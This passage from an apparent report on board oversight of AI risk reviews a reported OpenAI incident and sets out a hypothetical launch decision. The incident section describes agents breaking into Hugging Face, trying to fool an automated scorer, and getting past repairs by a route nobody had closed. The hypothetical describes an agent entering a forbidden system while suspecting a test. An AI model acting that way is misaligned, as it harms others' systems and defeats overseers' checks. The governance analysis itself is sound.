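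**Outside investigation.** Forlini reports that OpenAI gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and that METR praised this as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the alerts in May and June, so the groups weren't investigating whether staff should have acted sooner, which is what a board most needs to know. A committee should start the period under investigation at the earliest warning sign and choose at least one investigator itself. OpenAI's lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist them, and companies often keep such work confidential.

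A company's first public statement about an incident should separate facts from guesses. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Early explanations may be wrong, but a company that waits until it can explain everything will warn the victims too late.

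**Restarting.** OpenAI's restart on 7 July failed within a day because responders had closed only the routes they knew about, and the agents found another. Work should resume only after someone outside the team that made the repairs has tried and failed to get past them. Staff should also check whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, as Axios reports it sometimes did at OpenAI. The committee should let work resume in stages, starting with the least dangerous work, as OpenAI did after 20 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company tested the monitoring on an attack it already understood, so a committee would want to see it catch an unfamiliar one.

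### A launch date, a rival and three bad runs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new AI agent at its conference on a Tuesday. The Wednesday before, a rival releases a similar product. On Thursday, the developer's testers finish running the final version of the agent on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. In 3 of 200 runs, the agent tried to enter a computer system it had been told to leave alone, and in two of those three, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The developer's current model did not try to enter the system in any of its 200 runs.

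The result is ambiguous. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that all three cases involved the new one. But the new model's true rate on such tasks could also be almost 4%. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since most customers don't set impossible tasks. The head of testing wants another 2,000 runs, which would take nine days. Management estimates that missing the conference would cost $40 million.

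The board could defensibly postpone the launch and decide in advance that the release can go ahead if the agent misbehaves in no more than five of the 2,000 runs and never gets into the forbidden system. Testers should see about 30 cases if the true rate is 1.5% and about two if it is 0.1%, so the extra runs would very probably distinguish between the two rates. Setting the limit first prevents a later argument about whether nine cases is a good result.

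It could also defensibly launch on Tuesday without letting the agent run code or use other tools. Thirty customers would get the full version on isolated systems for 30 days. The company would offer the restricted model only in its own app for now, because outside developers could otherwise connect it to tools. This option depends on clear results in the misuse tests, since a model that only writes text can still help someone build a weapon.

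The following decision would be indefensible even if the agent never harmed anyone. On Friday, management repeats the test 50 times and sees no misbehaviour. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of 50 clean runs would be about 47%, so the new test shows very little. The slide for directors reads "no failures in latest testing" and leaves out the earlier runs. Nobody invites the head of testing. The chief executive talks mostly about the rival, and after 20 minutes the board approves the full launch. The minutes state that directors "discussed safety and were satisfied".

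Directors who saw all 250 runs, heard the head of testing and still voted for a full launch would be harder to condemn. But they would be risking other people's systems to save $40 million, when nine more days would probably settle the question.

The rival's launch makes delay more expensive, but the agent is no safer. A rival's model might matter if the danger were misuse, but an agent that breaks into systems on its own adds risk wherever it runs.

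### Are boards too slow and too distant?

Critics can reasonably object that part-time directors shouldn't make these decisions. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. No board can meet that quickly, and most directors couldn't interpret the agent's logs even if it did. An executive who waited for the board might lose the time needed to stop an attack.

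Directors can instead set limits in advance and leave staff to apply them. OpenAI's new rule is an example, although OpenAI does not describe it as the board's. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. On 27 June the hacking test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have to show that such an alert was false to keep the activity running. A board could require the same rule, let any on-call engineer stop work, and reserve the decision to restart for the committee.

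False alarms would delay training, but probably not by much. Four a year that each stopped a training run for half a day would take up two days, or about 0.5% of the year. Management might still press staff to dismiss alerts near a deadline, so internal audit should review a sample of the dismissed ones. The wording "expected to pause" also makes such pressure easier to apply than "must pause" would.

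Limits set in advance work less well against dangers nobody foresaw. OpenAI found that agents' behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The best protection is a general rule that staff stop an activity when they can't explain what the agents are doing, even if no specific limit applies.

Jackson has a more basic objection. He gives OpenAI credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks no private company should decide whether such a model is safe to release, because the company has strong financial reasons to release it and its competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to assess models and decide. Board procedures don't answer this objection, since directors work for the company too. But a board can make its limits harder to ignore by putting them in the published safety framework, which California law requires the largest developers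 to follow. Management could then relax a limit before a launch only by changing it publicly.

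## Judge a board's oversight from outside the company

Investors, regulators and journalists can tell fairly reliably how a board has organised its oversight of AI. They can find out a little about what the directors know, and much less about what the directors hear and do. For example, they can read the limits in a published safety framework and notice when the company changes them, but they can't watch the directors apply them.

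### What public documents contain

| Document | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy statement | Who sits on each committee, how often it met, and the directors' careers | What the committee discussed and whether it changed anything |
| Committee charter | Which risks, powers and qualifications the board has written down | Whether members use the powers |
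| Annual report | Which AI risks the company thinks investors should know about | How likely management thinks they are |
| Safety framework | Thresholds, safeguards and sometimes who decides | Whether staff and directors follow it |

A charter is most useful when outsiders can check it against other information. Alphabet's Audit Committee charter requires every member to be able to understand financial statements, and at least one to have worked in finance or accounting or have comparable experience. Anyone can compare that rule with the members' careers. A committee responsible for AI safety could have a similar rule about experience building or testing AI.

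Annual reports are less useful. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026). But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim that nobody warned them, so listing a risk doesn't mean the board has discussed it.

General statements about oversight don't help much either. In Meta's (2026) proxy statement to shareholders, lead independent director Robert Kimmitt wrote that the board "provided oversight of management's initiatives" on young users' health, platform integrity and content. A reader can't tell whether the directors changed any of those initiatives or only heard about them.

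### How many companies disclose board oversight of AI

Recent figures range from 8% of listed American companies to 54% of the very largest, mainly because researchers looked at different companies and counted different things.

The 8% comes from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser, which is a firm that advises investors on how to vote. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covered 3,048 companies, many of them much smaller than Alphabet or Meta. Of these, 245 (8%) disclosed that the board oversees AI, 9% disclosed an AI policy, and 16% disclosed a director with specialised AI skills. The highest figure, 54%, covers only the S&P 100. It is the share of those companies that Glass Lewis, another proxy adviser, found had disclosed board oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through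 Three Lenses* (2026).

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose board oversight of AI depends on what counts as disclosure. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) put it at about 15%. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly One-Third of Large U.S. Companies Now Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2025) put it at about a third, up more than 84% in a year, but included companies that disclosed directors' AI competency rather than oversight. The share that explicitly named AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to just over 20% in 2025, according to ISS figures in Mondaq's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*.

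EY found that the share of S&P 500 companies citing AI experience for at least one director also rose, from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, although only 5% of all directors had such experience. Companies write their own directors' biographies, so "AI experience" could mean building models or running a business that bought AI software.

All these counts measure what companies disclose, and companies disclose more when investors ask them to. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65% of US investors wanted companies to disclose the board's role in AI governance clearly, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). A company can satisfy these investors by adding one sentence to its proxy statement. The counts would therefore include a company that reports assigning AI to its audit committee, even if the committee discusses it for only ten minutes a year, but would miss a company whose board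 spends two days a year on AI and never mentions this publicly.

### The cybersecurity rule of 2023

The United States has already made this kind of disclosure compulsory for cybersecurity. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring public companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, which committee is responsible and how it hears about threats. It dropped a proposal to make them disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise.

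The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed cybersecurity expertise still rose from 15% in 2021 to 27% in 2025, PR Newswire reports, while the share with AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%. The rule may not explain this difference, because the share with technology expertise in general rose from 20% to 51% over the same years without a comparable rule.

Researchers have a harder time establishing whether the rule improved oversight, because it applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time and left few others for comparison. The rule also requires descriptions that a weak board could provide. Before it was attacked, SolarWinds had two cybersecurity committees and could truthfully have described a respectable system.

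A similar rule for AI would still be useful because it would make a company like Alphabet name the responsible committee. The rule would be more informative if it also made companies disclose facts that are hard to embellish, such as how many frontier models they released before the committee had seen the test results.

### What 12 safety frameworks promise about boards

In their 2025 assessment of 12 developers' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for every score.

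Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%, so companies could improve their governance a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on board-level oversight, and Anthropic scored 25%. The other nine companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 10% or less. Microsoft scored this low even though it got 90% for describing its governance publicly, so a company can publish a detailed account of its governance that includes very little about its board.

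Companies with equal scores can also differ in an important way, which is who makes the decision. Naver's board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, while OpenAI's management decides and its board can reverse the decision. Anthropic lost marks because its framework named no risk committee, although its board approved the framework and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust earned it 75% on a separate criterion for oversight by a body outside the board.

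Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promised. A conscientious board would score badly if the framework didn't mention it, and a company could score well without keeping its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised to share evaluation results.

The 2025 scores are out of date for at least five developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which found that these still sometimes lacked independent audits and "clear decision authority". Anthropic's changes came in February, when it removed its promise to pause on its own if safeguards were inadequate, and added regular risk reports and plans for improving safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that admitting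 constraints is better than keeping promises the company won't follow, but warns that competitors could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

Outsiders should also check which document contains a promise about the board. TensorFeed, a technology site, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary safety policy and a separate framework written to comply with the law. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is easier to drop.

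### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders who want a company to disclose more can put a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting. In December 2023, 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal on AI-generated misinformation. Fortune (2024) reported that Arjuna Capital, an activist investor, then led similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet. In 2025, Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, according to GeekWire. PRI records that a proposal at Alphabet that year, requesting an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights, won 14.3% of the vote.

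Boards usually reply that they already do enough. In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board opposed an independent assessment of AI misinformation partly because a company team had completed more than 350 testing exercises in 2025. Those exercises show effort, but the investors had asked for someone outside the company to judge the results. In response to a proposal on training data, the board said Alphabet keeps an "auditable" record of where its AI data comes from, but did not say that anyone independent had audited it.

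Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Investors may not have changed their minds much, since support for proposals that came back in 2026 was almost the same as the year before. It went from 12.4% to 12.3% for a report on AI data at Alphabet, from 9.9% to 10.2% for the same report at Meta, and from 20.1% to 18.4% for a report on data centres and emissions at Amazon. Less popular new proposals probably explain most of the latest fall.

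A proposal's absence from the ballot can also be misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals in the 2026 proxy season. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that season, and none reached a vote. A year earlier, it tried to exclude twelve, and four still reached a vote.

Proxy advisers seem to influence shareholder votes. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive* reports that directors opposed by the proxy adviser ISS in 2026 received 12.6 percentage points less support than those it backed, though investors may have disliked the same directors without its advice. ISS backed fewer environmental and social proposals than before, but it backed 84% of governance proposals, up from 56%, excluding requests for an independent chair. A request for AI oversight may therefore do better if investors present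 it as a question about the board rather than social policy.

Even so, a proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI won only 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may have worried about overloading the audit committee. An investor could vote against this proposal and still want a separate AI safety committee.

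### How to adjust a vote for insiders

Founders' extra votes make outside support look smaller than it is. If a proposal wins a fraction *f* of the votes cast, and insiders who cast a fraction *i* of the votes all oppose it, support among the remaining votes is:

*f* / (1 − *i*)

If a proposal gets 15% of the votes and insiders with 55% of the votes all oppose it, about 33% of the remaining votes (15 of 45 percentage points) support it.

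In Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), for example, the proposal for a report on AI data won 503.7 million of 4,968.7 million votes, or 10.1% with abstentions counted in the total. Shareholders at the meeting held 342.3 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, for a total of 3,423.1 million votes. If all of those votes opposed the proposal, it won about 33% of the rest.

The calculation requires insiders' share of the votes cast rather than their share of all eligible votes. Alphabet's Class B shares carry 58.9% of all its votes, but they made up about 68% of the votes cast on shareholder proposals because many other shareholders didn't vote. Using 58.9% would make support for the AI data report among the remaining votes look like 30% instead of 38%.

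*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates the Alphabet results below by assuming that every Class B share opposed a proposal. This gives the highest possible support among the other votes, although the paper calls the assumption "conservative", because any Class B votes in favour would have to be subtracted from the total in favour. Amazon has one vote per share, so its result needs no adjustment for share class. The table counts abstentions, so some results are slightly lower than Glass Lewis's.

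| Proposal in 2026 | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: independent assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta: report on AI data | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| Amazon: effect of AI and data centres on emissions targets | 18.4% | Not applicable |

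Most of the votes not cast by Alphabet's founders also went against the audit committee proposal, so the founders did not defeat it on their own. The adjusted results show that outside shareholders have been more interested in AI's data and misinformation issues than in who on the board oversees AI. None of these proposals was mainly about dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

Anyone reporting a vote should use the company's official count. Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026) reports about 27% support for an AI proposal at Meta, but in the official count, 27.1% was the support for holding an annual vote on executive pay. The brief also reports that support for AI proposals at Apple and four other companies in 2025 ranged from single digits to the low teens. That range doesn't fit the 20.1% at Amazon, so it needs checking for Apple too.

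### A ten-item checklist

The checklist below separates how a board is organised from what its directors know, hear and do, and applies each question to Alphabet as of early December 2026. "Unknown" doesn't mean "no", but the company should be able to resolve it. An investor can ask the board's chair about the unknowns, a regulator may be able to demand minutes, and a journalist can ask former employees. The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because a board with a perfect structure could still do nothing.

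| Area | Question | Where to look | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1. Does a charter make a named committee responsible for severe AI risks? | Committee charters | No; the risk committee's charter does not mention AI |
| Structure | 2. Do some releases need directors' approval? | Safety framework, charters | No published rule |
| Knowledge | 3. Has anyone on the responsible committee built or tested AI systems? | Biographies in the proxy statement | Not clearly; two eminent scientists on the board sit on a different committee |
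| Knowledge | 4. Who teaches directors about severe AI risks? | Proxy statement | Unknown |
| Information | 5. Must test results reach directors before a release? | Safety framework | No published rule |
| Information | 6. Do safety staff report directly to a board committee? | Charters, company announcements | Unknown |
| Information | 7. Can external evaluators publish without the company's approval? | Evaluators' own statements | Unknown; the proxy statement names three evaluators but not their terms |
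| Action | 8. How often does the responsible committee meet? | Proxy statement | The risk committee met once in 2025, after the board created it in October |
| Action | 9. Have directors ever delayed, restricted or stopped a release? | Incident reports, court records, interviews | Unknown |
| Action | 10. When the company weakened its safety framework, did it explain why? | Old and new versions of the framework | Not clearly, when Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" |
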